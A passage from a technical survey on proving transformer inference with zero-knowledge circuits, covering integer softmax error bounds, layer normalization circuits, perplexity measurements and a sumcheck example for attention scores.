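The row sum doesn't reliably indicate the L1 error. Changing the shift from 625 to 626 brings the sum of the weights in the shift design to 65,486, which is 50 units from the correct total instead of 224. But the L1 error hardly changes, at 221 units, because the highest weight is now too low and the other three are too high.

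### From scores to attention weights

Real scores are rarely whole numbers, so rounding usually changes them before softmax begins. How much this matters depends on how strongly softmax reacts to small changes in its input. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives an exact answer. If every score in a row changes by at most a small amount δ, the L1 change in the attention weights is at most

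4 · P · (1 − P) · δ.

P is the total weight of the group of tokens whose total weight is closest to one half. The weights change by this full amount when every score in the group rises by δ and every other score falls by δ.

In the example, the best group is the first token alone, with P = 0.644, so the factor is 4 · 0.644 · 0.356 = 0.917. At a scale of 256, rounding changes a score by at most 1/512, or 0.00195. If the four scores were not whole numbers but gave about the same weights, rounding them could cause an L1 error of up to 0.0018 in the weights.

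The factor 4P(1 − P) is at most 1, so the L1 error from rounded scores is at most the largest error in a single score, no matter how long the row is.

*SoftMax Is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2026) proves a related bound that uses the same distance measure for changes in the scores and in the weights. The bound says that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input. Earlier work usually assumed a constant of 1, but Nair shows that ½ is correct for a family of distance measures, including the L1 error and the largest single error. By this bound, if no score is off by more than 0.00195, then no attention weight is off by more than 0.001.

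For the L1 error of a long row, this bound is much weaker than Emadi's. If 2,048 scores are each off by 1/512, their total error is 4, and half of that is 2. Two rows of weights can never be more than 2 apart, so the bound gives no information about the error. Emadi's bound for the same row is 0.00195. It is smaller because it limits the total error in the weights using the largest error in any one score. This suits rounding, where every score can be slightly wrong at once.

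With zkGPT's 16-bit values, scores that span a range of 64 have a scale of 1,024, and rounding them causes an L1 error of at most 0.0005. In zkLLM the scores have a scale of 2⁶⁴, so the error from rounding at that scale is negligible. zkLLM's scores still contain errors because the prover rounds the embeddings and the model's weights before multiplying them, but the same bound applies to the resulting errors in the scores.

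Softmax is much less sensitive to errors in the scores when one token has nearly all of the weight. If a token has 99% of it, the factor is 4 · 0.99 · 0.01, or about 0.04. Emadi tested how common such rows are in the early training of three models with 774 million parameters. The average highest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but in every sampled layer and at every checkpoint, at least half of the sampled rows had a factor close to 1. This is because some group of tokens usually has about half of the weight, even when no single token does. A prover should therefore assume that an error in the scores reaches the weights at nearly full size.

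### The error bound for zkLLM

Sun and colleagues bound the L1 error of zkAttn in their Theorem 7.1. zkLLM ignores the lowest digits of a gap, uses the highest only to set the exponential to zero, and looks up each of the m middle digits in its own table of rounded exponentials. The bound depends on the row length n, the output scale θ, and m.

The first step concerns the middle digits. Rounding changes a table entry by at most half a unit, so the smallest entry in a table can have the largest percentage error. Let t be the cutoff, which is the gap between score and shift at which the exponential becomes zero. The largest values of all the middle digits together represent a gap of almost exactly t, so the smallest entries of the m tables multiply to θ · exp(−t). For a fixed product, the worst combined error is lowest when these smallest entries are all equal. The relative error of an attention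 weight is then at most

(1 + ½ · (exp(t)/θ)^(1/m))^m − 1 ≈ (m/2) · (exp(t)/θ)^(1/m).

This step also gives the rule for dividing θ among the tables. In the example, the tables for the high and low digits both had a scale of 256. Their smallest entries before rounding are 5.3 and 226.8, and the bound on the relative error is nearly 10%. The rule changes the scales to about 1,673 and 39.2, which makes both smallest entries 34.7 and lowers the bound to 2.9%.

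The rule limits the error in the worst row but can make other rows less accurate. For the example row, it raises the L1 error from 0.0034 to 0.0083, because all four gaps have the low digit 17, whose entry of 36.66 rounds up to 37. Scales of 1,024 and 64, which an earlier section used for one of the gaps, give an error of 0.0010 for the whole row.

The second step turns the relative error into an L1 error. The exact weights sum to one, so if each is off by at most 1%, the total error is at most 0.01. Tokens beyond the cutoff need a separate term. Each of them loses at most exp(−t), and there are fewer than n of them, so together they lose less than n · exp(−t). The L1 error is therefore at most about

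(m/2) · (exp(t)/θ)^(1/m) + n · exp(−t).

A higher cutoff increases the first term, because the tables then contain smaller entries, and reduces the second. The sum is lowest at

t = (m · ln(2n) + ln θ) / (m + 1).

Inserting this value gives the theorem's result, an L1 error of order

m · (n/θ)^(1/(m+1)).

Two small errors are missing from this formula. One comes from the dropped digits, which in zkLLM's configuration change a weight by about a millionth. The other comes from rounding the shift. The proof in the appendix includes a term of about 1/(2γ√d) for it, where γ is the scale of the scores before the division by √d, but omits the term in the last line. With γ = 2¹⁶ and d = 128 the term is 0.0000007, so the omission is harmless. (In the example, γ√d is only 256, so the same term is 0.002, which is not negligible compared with the other errors.)

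For a row of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Middle digits | θ = 2¹⁶ | θ = 2²⁴ | θ = 2³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.079 |

The constant omitted from the order-of-magnitude estimate matters little here. For two middle digits, evaluating the bound directly gives 0.63 and 0.015, compared with 0.63 and 0.016 from the estimate.

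With two middle digits, halving the error requires a θ eight times as large.

Sun and colleagues also use the bound as the tolerance for the row sum, since an honest prover must be able to prove every row. With two middle digits and θ = 2¹⁶, the circuit would have to accept any total between 37% and 163% of the correct one. A larger θ is therefore needed for a strict check as well as for accurate weights.

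For the division design, let σ be the scale of the exponentials. Rounding changes each scaled exponential by at most 1/2, and their sum is at least σ because the highest score contributes σ. The L1 error for n tokens is therefore at most n/σ before the final rounding. For 2,048 tokens and σ = 2¹⁶, this is 0.031, far below the 0.63 for zkLLM with two middle digits at the same scale, because zkLLM multiplies rounded factors. For the 32 tokens in zkGPT's measurements, it is 0.0005.

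### Which output scale fits the reported error?

Sun and colleagues report an L1 error of about 0.01 for texts of 2,048 tokens, using two digits that affect the exponential. They don't state θ for these experiments, and elsewhere they require only that it be a multiple of the scale of Q, K and V. According to the theorem's formula, an error of 0.01 needs a θ of about 2³⁴.

But the theorem doesn't quite describe the tables in the experiments. For θ = 2³², the theorem's best cutoff is a gap of about 13. In the experiments, the highest digit goes up to 65,535 units of QKᵀ, so the tables extend to a gap of about 5,800 when d is 128. The smallest entry in the highest table is practically zero before rounding, so the theorem's limit on that entry's relative error is useless.

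Absolute errors give a usable limit for these tables. Let θ₄ and θ₅ be the scales for the fourth and fifth digits, whose product is θ. The fourth digit's factor always lies between 0.915 and 1, so rounding it changes each weight by a small percentage. Rounding the fifth digit's factor changes each weight by at most 1/(2θ₅), however small the weight is. Adding these errors over the row gives an L1 error of at most about

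0.55/θ₄ + n/(2θ₅),

plus a much smaller term for the product of the two rounding errors.

If θ is 2³² and each table has a scale of 2¹⁶, this is 0.016. Dividing the same θ better, with a larger scale for the fifth digit, reduces it to 0.0007. If θ is only 2¹⁶, the best division gives 0.19. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10⁻² for every row requires a θ of at least about 2²⁵.

The reported error is therefore credible for a scale such as 2³², but a scale of 2¹⁶ could not guarantee it. Sun and colleagues don't make clear whether 10⁻² is a guarantee or a measurement. Ordinary rows could have an error that small even at a lower scale, because most roundings change an entry by much less than half a unit. A token with a very low score also has a weight so close to zero that making it zero adds almost no error.

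They describe the error as comparable to that of half-precision floating-point arithmetic, which is common in language models. For the attention weights alone, this comparison understates the error. Half precision keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding a row of weights to it causes an L1 error of at most 0.0005. The comparison is fairer if the scores are also in half precision. Between 16 and 32, neighboring numbers in this format are 1/64 apart, so rounding can change a score by 1/128. By Emadi's bound, that can cause an L1 error of nearly 0.008.

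### From attention weights to the output

If the weight of token j is off by Δⱼ, multiplying the weights by V gives an output that is off by

Δ₁v₁ + Δ₂v₂ + … + Δₙvₙ,

which is at most the L1 error times the largest absolute value in that column of V.

With the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the four tokens, the exact output is 15.073. The weights from the shift design give 15.161, an error of 0.088, which is within the limit of 0.0034 · 40 = 0.137. The weights from the division design give 15.101, an error of 0.027.

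The division design benefits here because its weights add up to exactly one. Any excess in one weight is matched by a shortfall in the others, so the output error depends only on the differences between the values. If all four tokens had the value 40, the division design would return exactly 40, while the shift design would return 40.14 because its weights add up to 0.34% too much. An error in the sum of the weights scales the entire output of an attention head up or down.

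V also contains errors from earlier layers. A weighted average can't be further off than the worst of the numbers it averages, so these errors don't grow when attention mixes the tokens. Emadi proves this for weights that sum to one. In zkLLM the row sum can slightly exceed one, which can enlarge the errors by the same percentage.

Errors in an attention layer's input reach its output through V and also through the scores, which are computed from Q and K. Emadi bounds these two effects separately. The bound on the effect through V depends on the size of the matrices that produce V and the output. The bound on the effect through the scores also depends on the matrices for Q and K, on the factor 4P(1 − P), and on the square of the input's size. Neither bound grows with the length of the text. Between attention layers, normalization can enlarge an error again if it divides by a small number.

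Wang measured how errors accumulate in GPT-2-small when lookup tables replace softmax, normalization and the activation function. After 12 layers, the largest error in any intermediate value had a median below 0.004 over 1,000 text sequences. In Wang's model of this growth, each layer adds an error of at most 0.00015 and increases the errors from earlier layers by 5%. An error from the first layer would then be about 1.7 times as large after the twelfth, so most of the final error comes from the sum of the twelve layers' small errors rather than from amplification.

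The error grew more slowly in a different 12-layer transformer, where it typically rose from 0.00005 with one approximated layer to 0.00014 with all twelve. If the twelve layers' errors had the same size and direction, the total would have been twelve times the error from one layer, so they must have partly canceled.

### The effect on predictions

Perplexity shows whether these errors affect a model's predictions. It is the exponential of the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

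Sun and colleagues measured the perplexity of eight models on C4, a collection of web pages, before and after converting the models to integers. Qu and colleagues measured GPT-2's perplexity on three standard collections of text.

| System | Model | Text | Original | Integer version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | OPT-125M | C4 | 26.56 | 26.65 | 0.34% |
| zkLLM | OPT-350M | C4 | 22.59 | 22.66 | 0.31% |
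| zkLLM | OPT-1.3B | C4 | 16.07 | 16.12 | 0.31% |
| zkLLM | OPT-2.7B | C4 | 14.34 | 14.37 | 0.21% |
| zkLLM | OPT-6.7B | C4 | 12.71 | 12.73 | 0.16% |
| zkLLM | OPT-13B | C4 | 12.06 | 12.07 | 0.08% |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-7B | C4 | 7.036 | 7.049 | 0.18% |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | C4 | 6.520 | 6.528 | 0.12% |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | WikiText2 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 0.7% |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | PTB | 41.3 | 41.7 | 1.0% |
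| zkGPT | GPT-2 | LAMBADA | 48.4 | 48.7 | 0.6% |

All the increases in perplexity are small, and within each family they are smaller for the larger models. OPT-125M has more than twice the perplexity of OPT-13B, so replacing the large model with the small one would raise perplexity hundreds of times more than converting either to integers.

Wang lists zkGPT's perplexity increase as 0.05% to 0.5%, but Qu and colleagues' figures give 0.6% to 1.0%. Wang probably took their phrase "less than 0.5", which refers to perplexity points, as a percentage.

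zkGPT's larger increase doesn't mean that dividing by the sum is less accurate than choosing a shift. The two systems used different models and texts, and they also round differently. zkGPT fits every value into 16 bits, whereas zkLLM lets intermediate results grow much larger. zkGPT also replaces the activation function GELU with an approximation that is off by up to 0.012, more than many of the rounding errors. Qu and colleagues don't say whether the model they tested for perplexity includes this approximation.

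*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves the generation of whole replies by GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The paper reports no significant loss in accuracy, which is too general to compare with the percentages in the table.

An integer model can have almost the same perplexity as the original and still write a different reply to the same prompt. In a perplexity test, the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every position, even if it would have predicted different ones. When it generates a reply, it receives its own earlier tokens instead, so a small error that changes one token can also change all later ones.

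### Measuring softmax on its own

The figures for zkLLM and zkGPT compare a floating-point model with one that uses integers for every operation, so they combine the effects of softmax, normalization, activation functions and rounded weights. Isolating the effect of softmax would require replacing only that operation with its integer version. Neither paper reports such a test.

The results still give a rough idea of how much softmax can matter. In zkLLM, the embeddings and the model's weights are accurate to within 1/131,072, so an L1 error of 10⁻² in the attention weights is probably one of the largest errors in the model. Perplexity rose by at most 0.34% in the models tested, so softmax alone could have raised it by more than that only if other errors happened to cancel part of its effect.

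Wang tested softmax alone by replacing the ordinary softmax in GPT-2-small with NanoZK's lookup version and running the model on WikiText-2. The average of −ln(q) changed by less than 0.0001 per token, so perplexity changed by less than 0.01%. In zkLLM's measurements, the increase for the whole of OPT-125M is more than 30 times as large.

He also directly measured the error in more than 496,000 attention weights, in rows of 8 to 128 tokens. The average error was 0.0000072 per weight. If that average holds for a row of 128 tokens, the row's L1 error is about 0.0009, less than a third of the error in the example row.

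Wang reports that all the approximations together change perplexity by less than 0.01% across six combinations of model and text. The evidence for this is weaker than for softmax alone. In the main text, the six combinations are GPT-2, GPT-2-Medium and TinyLLaMA, each on two collections of text. The appendix instead lists GPT-2-small on three collections, GPT-2-medium on one, a toy model trained on Shakespeare, and a single layer of LLaMA-7B, for which it gives no perplexity.

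The perplexities in that list have only two decimals, too few to confirm a change below 0.01%. GPT-2-small, for instance, has 29.41 before and after, but two numbers that both round to 29.41 can differ by 0.03%. Wang attributes the limit of 0.0001 to double-precision arithmetic, but that is accurate to about 16 digits.

The test can detect a bad approximation, since the simple polynomials mentioned earlier raised perplexity by 106% to 136%. So the small change with lookup tables is evidence that the tables are accurate enough, at least for short texts.

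As an earlier section showed, NanoZK's clipping of low scores matters more in longer texts. The other designs can also have larger rounding errors in longer rows. The error bound in Theorem 7.1 grows with the cube root of the row length for two middle digits, and the bound for the division design grows in proportion to the length. Sun and colleagues' measurements at 2,048 tokens are the best evidence for longer texts, although they cover the whole model and not softmax alone.

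## How is layer normalization proved?

GPT-2 and most newer language models normalize each token's row of numbers before every attention step, and again before the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. LayerNorm has no exponential, and a circuit can check its square root and divisions with the inequalities from an earlier section. But every entry of every row needs its own division, and dividing by a small number magnifies rounding errors from earlier layers.

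### What the prover can merge into the weights

A prover can merge batch normalization into the preceding layer's weights because the mean and standard deviation are fixed after training. It rescales the weight matrix once, adds a constant, and skips the normalization.

No fixed matrix can replace LayerNorm. The row (1, 3, 5, 7) has mean 4 and variance 5, so LayerNorm (leaving out γ, β and ε) turns it into about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Doubling the row to (2, 6, 10, 14) doubles both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation σ, so the output stays the same. Multiplying by a fixed matrix would double the output.

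The prover can still fold some parts of LayerNorm into the weights. The normalized row usually goes straight into a matrix multiplication, so the prover can multiply γ into that matrix and turn β into a constant added afterwards. Subtracting the mean is also linear, so the prover could build it into all the matrices whose outputs add up to the row, leaving only the division by σ as a separate step.

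### Separate roundings

Qu and colleagues start with an encoding that rounds after every step. For a row of n integers x₁, …, xₙ, the prover computes

1. the mean, m = round((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n),
2. the variance, v = round(((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²)/n),
3. the standard deviation, s = round(√v),
4. the quotients (xᵢ − m)/s, rounded at a suitable scale,
5. the outputs, which are the quotients multiplied by γᵢ, plus βᵢ, rounded again.

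The first three roundings happen once per row and the last two once per entry, so t tokens require 3t + 2tn roundings.

For the row (1, 3, 5, 7), m is 4, v is 5 and s is 2. The quotients are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are 12% too large in magnitude because √5 is about 2.236. With a scale of 256, the row becomes (256, 768, 1,280, 1,792) and s becomes 572, so the quotients are correct to within 0.1%.

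Rounding the mean causes a different error. The row (1, 3, 5, 8) has a mean of 4.25, which rounds to 4. The differences from the rounded mean are −3, −1, 1 and 4, which add up to 1 instead of 0, so the whole normalized row is slightly too high.

### The fused version

Constraint fusion removes the rounded mean and variance. The circuit avoids fractions by multiplying every distance from the mean by n. With S for the sum of the row, n · (xᵢ − μ) equals n · xᵢ − S, which is an integer. The circuit squares these integers and adds them up:

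D = (n · x₁ − S)² + … + (n · xₙ − S)².

Each term is n² times a squared distance from the mean, and the squared distances add up to n · σ². Therefore D = n³σ², and the standard deviation is √(D/n³). If s is this number rounded to the nearest integer, the earlier rounding inequality for square roots, multiplied by n³, gives the relation that the circuit checks:

n³ · (2s − 1)² ≤ 4D < n³ · (2s + 1)².

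For (1, 3, 5, 7), n is 4 and S is 16. The four integers are −12, −4, 4 and 12, so D = 144 + 16 + 16 + 144 = 320. The prover supplies s = 2. The left side is 64 · 9 = 576, the middle is 1,280 and the right side is 64 · 25 = 1,600, so the circuit accepts. It would reject s = 3, because the left side would then be 1,600, which is more than 1,280.

The overview in the paper by Qu and colleagues prints a different relation,

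n · (2s − 1)² ≤ D < n · (2s + 1)².

This lacks a factor of n² on both sides and a factor of 4 in the middle. It rejects the correct answer for the example, because 4 · 25 = 100 is less than 320, and it accepts 4, because 320 lies between 4 · 49 = 196 and 4 · 81 = 324. In general it accepts about n/2 times the true standard deviation, which is 384 times too large for GPT-2's rows of 768 numbers. The paper's later formula for the fused layer also wrongly divides D by n² instead of n³, which makes the result √n times too large.

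Both are probably printing errors, because the integer version of GPT-2 predicts text almost as well as the original, which it couldn't do if it divided by numbers this far off. But a perplexity test doesn't show which relation the prover's circuit enforces. That depends on the code, which is public in the software archive *ZK-GPT* (2025).

The correct relation also has a simpler form. D is always a multiple of n, because it equals n · (n · Q − S²), where Q is the sum of the squares x₁² + … + xₙ². Dividing by n leaves

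n² · (2s − 1)² ≤ 4 · (n · Q − S²) < n² · (2s + 1)².

In the example, Q is 84 and the relation becomes 144 ≤ 320 < 400. For rows of 768 16-bit numbers, this reduces the largest value in the check from about 61 bits to about 52. Both sizes fit easily into zkGPT's 254-bit field, but smaller gaps allow a shorter range table.

The fused circuit also merges the quotient with the multiplication by γᵢ and the addition of βᵢ. It rounds only the final output,

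γᵢ · (n · xᵢ − S)/(n · s) + βᵢ,

after adjusting for the scales. The mean never appears as a rounded number, so the normalized row no longer drifts up or down.

### What fusion saves

Fusion reduces the number of roundings in each normalization layer from 3t + 2tn to t + tn. With t = 32 tokens and rows of n = 768 numbers, the count falls from 49,248 to 24,608. (The paper gives 49,224 for the unfused version, which doesn't match its formula.) Nearly all the saving comes from merging the quotient with the output. Merging the mean and variance into the square root removes only 64 roundings, but it also makes the result more accurate.

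The circuit could also put the formula for σ directly into the formula for each output, so that it wouldn't have to round σ. Qu and colleagues decided against this because it would remove only 32 of the 24,608 roundings and make every output's check longer. They estimate that the arithmetic and commitments for this step would grow by a factor of the row length.

To remove the square root from an inequality, the circuit has to square both sides, which makes 1.34 and −1.34 indistinguishable. Every non-constant row has entries on both sides of its mean, so the circuit would also have to prove the sign of each entry.

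The extra merger would make the outputs more accurate, since rounding σ caused the 12% error in the small example. But storing σ at a finer scale would give most of that benefit with less work. In zkGPT, σ has the same scale as the row. At a scale 256 times finer, s would be 572 instead of 2 even for the unscaled row (1, 3, 5, 7), and the circuit would still need only one rounding per row for σ.

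### A table of inverse square roots

A circuit can also look up 1/σ and multiply by it, instead of checking a square root and then dividing. Sun and colleagues use two lookups for this in zkLLM. Squaring doubles the number of digits, so the variance is too large to index a table directly. One lookup proves that the prover scaled the variance down correctly, and the other finds the inverse square root of the smaller number.

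*zkLLMPoT* describes this method in more detail and uses a single construction for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. At a scale of 256, the distances from the mean in the example are −768, −256, 256 and 768. Their squares add up to 1,310,720. The prover proves this sum with a sumcheck that covers all rows at once.

Suppose the table has 4,096 rows. The prover divides the sum by 512 to get 2,560 with remainder 0, and a range check proves that the remainder is between 0 and 511. Row 2,560 contains 29,309, which is 1/√5 at a scale of 65,536. The table's entries already include the division by n, so it takes no extra work. The prover then multiplies each distance by 29,309. For the last entry, 768 · 29,309 represents 1.34166, while the exact value is 1.34164.

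Subtracting the mean adds very little to this proof. A sumcheck system treats a row as a polynomial, and for (1, 3, 5, 7) that polynomial is 1 + 2a + 4b. It gives the four entries when a and b are each 0 or 1, and it gives their mean, 4, when a and b are both ½. The field has an exact ½, the inverse of 2, so the verifier can get the mean from one additional evaluation and doesn't need another sumcheck. (If the prover has padded the row with zeros, the result also needs a constant correction.)

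Scaling down is the method's weak point. If the prover always divides by 512, sums of 5,120 and 5,600 both lead to entry 10 of the table, although their standard deviations differ by almost 5%. Rows with a small σ therefore lose the most precision. Choosing a separate divisor for each row would solve this, much as Sable picks a power of two for each softmax sum.

Looking up 1/σ saves work for each row but not for each entry. The products have a larger scale than the row, so the prover still has to round each one, as in zkGPT after fusion. The formulas in *zkLLMPoT* also leave out γ and β, which the prover can merge into the next matrix. In the paper's measurements with 512 tokens, normalization took 2.6 to 3.1 of the 41 to 59 seconds needed for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while softmax took more than half.

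### What RMSNorm saves

RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, r, without subtracting the mean first. The fused relation becomes

n · (2r − 1)² ≤ 4 · (x₁² + … + xₙ²) < n · (2r + 1)².

For (1, 3, 5, 7), the squares add up to 84 and the root mean square is √21 ≈ 4.58, so the prover supplies the rounded value, 5. The circuit checks that 4 · 84 = 336 lies between 4 · 81 = 324 and 4 · 121 = 484.

Dropping the mean saves one rounding per row in an encoding with separate roundings. It saves none after fusion, because the fused LayerNorm doesn't round the mean either, but it still makes the calculation shorter and the numbers smaller. The factor n³ shrinks to n, which removes about 19 bits for rows of 768 numbers. This reduction matters more for a system with a small prime than for zkGPT.

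The framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* proves RMSNorm for DeepSeek-V3 with separate steps. The prover divides the sum of squares by n and supplies the quotient Q and the remainder. It then supplies r, and the circuit checks that

r² ≤ Q + 1 < (r + 1)².

The added 1 replaces ε. In the example, Q is 21, so r is 4, because 22 lies between 4² and 5². This method always rounds down, so r can be off by almost one unit instead of half a unit.

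The prover doesn't need Q or the remainder. The relation n · r² ≤ x₁² + … + xₙ² + n < n · (r + 1)² accepts exactly the same r, because r² and (r + 1)² are integers and adding the fraction lost in the division back to Q + 1 doesn't change how it compares with either of them.

As with softmax, the framework splits long rows into segments. Each segment's proof records the sum of the segment's squared entries, and merging the proofs adds these sums. RMSNorm is simpler to split than softmax because the segments don't need a shared maximum.

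### Small standard deviations magnify errors

*Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much small errors in the input to normalization can change its output. For LayerNorm without γ and ε, the output error can be up to 1/σ times the input error, with each error measured as the length of the vector of differences.

The row (3.97, 3.99, 4.01, 4.03) has the same LayerNorm output as (1, 3, 5, 7), but its σ is 100 times smaller. If the third entry of each row is 0.01 too high, the third output changes as follows:

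| Row | σ | Exact output | Output with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5, 7) | 2.236 | 0.447 | 0.450 |
| (3.97, 3.99, 4.01, 4.03) | 0.0224 | 0.447 | 0.734 |

Rounding to integers has the same effect. At a scale of 256, the narrow row becomes (1,016, 1,021, 1,027, 1,032). The distances from the mean are −8, −3, 3 and 8, and s = 6, so the third output is 0.5 instead of 0.447. The wide row's error at this scale is below 0.1%.

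Buehlmaier (2026), in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, finds the same inverse relationship in looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly. LayerNorm makes the block less sensitive to small changes in the numbers that pass through the loop when those numbers are larger.

RMSNorm magnifies errors by at most 1/r, where r is the root mean square. Since r² equals μ² + σ², r is never smaller than σ, so RMSNorm's limit is never higher than LayerNorm's on the same row. For the narrow row, the limit is about 0.25 for RMSNorm, compared with 45 for LayerNorm.

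Budzinskiy and colleagues also compare the relative errors of LayerNorm and RMSNorm. If every entry of a row is off by at most some small percentage, each RMSNorm output is off by at most about twice that percentage. LayerNorm has no such limit, because an entry can lie very close to the mean. In the narrow row, changing 4.01 by 0.1% changes its distance from the mean by 30%. They conclude that RMSNorm appears more numerically stable.

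For a proof with integers, this second comparison overstates LayerNorm's disadvantage. A large relative error in an entry near the mean can be a small absolute error, because the output there is close to zero. The next matrix multiplication adds up absolute errors, so 1/σ is the more useful measure.

Normalizing a row before attention also limits some errors by keeping the row's size constant. An attention score is the product of two vectors computed from the input, so larger inputs lead to larger errors in the scores. In experiments by Budzinskiy and colleagues with a single attention step, the error grew roughly with the square of the input's size.

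### What ε does in a circuit

LayerNorm divides by √(σ² + ε), where ε prevents division by zero and also limits how much normalization can magnify errors. The divisor is never smaller than √ε, so the magnification can't exceed 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common value ε = 0.00001.

A circuit has to convert ε to an integer as well. The circuit adds ε to a variance, so the scale of ε is the square of the row's scale. At a row scale of 256, an ε of 0.00001 becomes 0.66, which rounds to 1. At a row scale of 100, it becomes 0.1, which rounds to 0. At a row scale of 65,536, it becomes 42,950, and rounding hardly changes it.

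Qu and colleagues' formulas for zkGPT contain no ε, so an honest prover can't prove some rows. For the row (4, 4, 4, 5), D is 12 and 4D is 48. The left side of the relation is at least n³ = 64, because 2s − 1 is odd and its square is at least 1. No value of s satisfies the relation, and the same is true of every row whose standard deviation is less than half a unit.

Adding an integer ε of at least 1 solves the problem. With E for this integer, the relation becomes

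n³ · (2s − 1)² ≤ 4 · (D + n³ · E) < n³ · (2s + 1)².

For (4, 4, 4, 5) and E = 1, the middle term is 304. The prover can supply s = 1, since 304 lies between 64 and 576. In general, the number under the square root is now at least 1, so s is at least 1 and every row has a valid s. A table of inverse square roots can include ε in its entries, which also makes the entry for zero variance finite.

Setting ε to one unit, as the DeepSeek framework does, always prevents division by zero, but the real number that unit represents depends on the scale. It is about 0.000015 at a scale of 256 and less than a billionth at a scale of 65,536. If that number differs from the ε used in training, rows with a very small σ or root mean square are normalized differently than in the original model.

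### Can one precision serve every layer?

Jo (2026) argues in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* that 1/σ is the only factor in a transformer with layer normalization that depends on the data and magnifies the errors from each layer. If σ stays above some minimum for typical inputs, the same integer precision is enough at every depth, and the work of proving the model grows almost in proportion to the number of layers. If normalization instead magnified errors in every layer, a deeper model would need more precise integers, and its proof would take more work per layer.

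Attention's sensitivity also depends on the data, through the factor 4P(1 − P) in Emadi's bound. That factor never exceeds 1, while 1/σ is limited only by ε, so it makes sense to single out 1/σ as the dangerous factor.

A minimum for σ limits how much an error can grow in one layer, but the growth still compounds across layers. If every layer increased earlier errors by 5%, as in Wang's model for GPT-2, an error would be about 130 times as large after 100 layers, and the prover would need about one more bit of precision for every 14 layers. For one precision to work at any depth, the growth has to level off. It can level off because each layer adds its output to the row, which tends to make σ larger in later layers.

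The worst-case analysis by Budzinskiy and colleagues is far more pessimistic. Their bound on the relative error grows by a factor of at least 9 per layer with RMSNorm and at least 16 with LayerNorm. Over 12 layers, a factor of 16 per layer compounds to almost 300 trillion, so the bound is too large to be useful for a real model at the precisions provers use.

They also ran a simulation with 40 identical layers, random weights and rows of only 20 numbers. The average error did grow almost exponentially, but the median error was orders of magnitude lower, because a few runs with very large errors dominated the average. The simulation rounded values to a fixed number of significant digits, as floating-point arithmetic does. It shows that large errors are possible but gives little evidence of how often they occur in practice.

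Trained models give better evidence for Jo's conclusion. Sun and colleagues used the same scale for all the models they converted to integers, yet perplexity rose less for OPT-13B, which has 40 layers, than for OPT-125M, which has 12. The larger model also has longer rows, so this isn't a clean test of depth, but more than three times as many layers didn't require a finer scale. Jo points out that whether a fixed precision remains sufficient as layers are added is a property of the network, and that integer inference without proofs depends on it too. Experience with such models therefore also applies to proofs.

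All of this concerns typical inputs. Whoever chooses the prompt could look for one that produces a very small σ in some layer. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the integer calculation, but the integer model's reply could differ from the original model's. A circuit could guard against this with one more range check per row, requiring s to exceed an agreed minimum. The provider could not then prove a reply to such a prompt.

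## How is a whole attention layer proved, and what do longer texts change?

An attention layer receives one normalized row of numbers for every token. In GPT-2, the layer has 12 heads, and each query, key and value in a head has 64 numbers. The layer puts the heads' outputs side by side, multiplies them by another weight matrix and adds the result to the rows from before normalization.

The table shows how many values the prover has to supply and commit to for one attention head in the optimized circuit of Qu and colleagues, with a short text and with a long one.

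| Step | What the circuit checks | Values for 32 tokens | Values for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Three matrix products, rounding | 6,144 | 196,608 |
| Scores | Product QKᵀ, rounding | 528 | 524,800 |
| Row maximums | Comparisons | 32 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | Table lookups | 528 | 524,800 |
| Outputs | Product with V, division by the row sum | 2,048 | 65,536 |

The table leaves out the differences that the prover range-checks, which it also commits to. The longer text has 32 times as many tokens but needs 141 times as many committed values. The scores and exponentials grow from a small part of the total at 32 tokens to 80% of it at 1,024 tokens.

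The prover doesn't commit to the matrix products before rounding. The circuit can derive those from the committed values with sums and products alone.

### The product of queries and keys

To see how sumcheck proves QKᵀ, suppose a text has two tokens and each query and key has two numbers. The queries are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the keys are (2, 1) and (1, 3). QKᵀ then has the rows (4, 7) and (7, 6).

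Like the row in the previous section, this matrix becomes a polynomial that gives the four entries when its variables are 0 or 1. One variable, a, selects the row, and another, b, selects the column:

4(1 − a)(1 − b) + 7(1 − a)b + 7a(1 − b) + 6ab.

The verifier picks random values for both, say a = 5 and b = 2. The polynomial equals −15 at this point, and the prover has to show that this value follows from Q and K. At a = 5, the two queries combine into −4 · (1, 2) + 5 · (3, 1) = (11, −3). At b = 2, the two keys combine into −1 · (2, 1) + 2 · (1, 3) = (0, 5). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 11 · 0 + (−3) · 5 = −15, as required. This single product of two short rows replaces all four scores, and for 1,024 tokens it would replace more than a million.

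The remaining sum has one term for each number in a query, and sumcheck reduces it to a single point. Let c select the number within the query. The combined rows become the polynomials 11 − 14c and 5c, whose product is 55c − 70c². The prover sends this product to the verifier, who checks that its values at c = 0 and c = 1, which are 0 and −15, add up to −15. The verifier then picks a third random number, say c = 3, where the product is −465.

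The remaining two claims are that, at the chosen points, the polynomial for Q equals −31 and the one for K equals 15. Their product is −465, as required. With 64 numbers per query, the same procedure takes six rounds instead of one. Transposing K takes no work because it only changes which variable selects the row. Qu and colleagues add variables that select the matrix product, so one sumcheck can handle all the heads.

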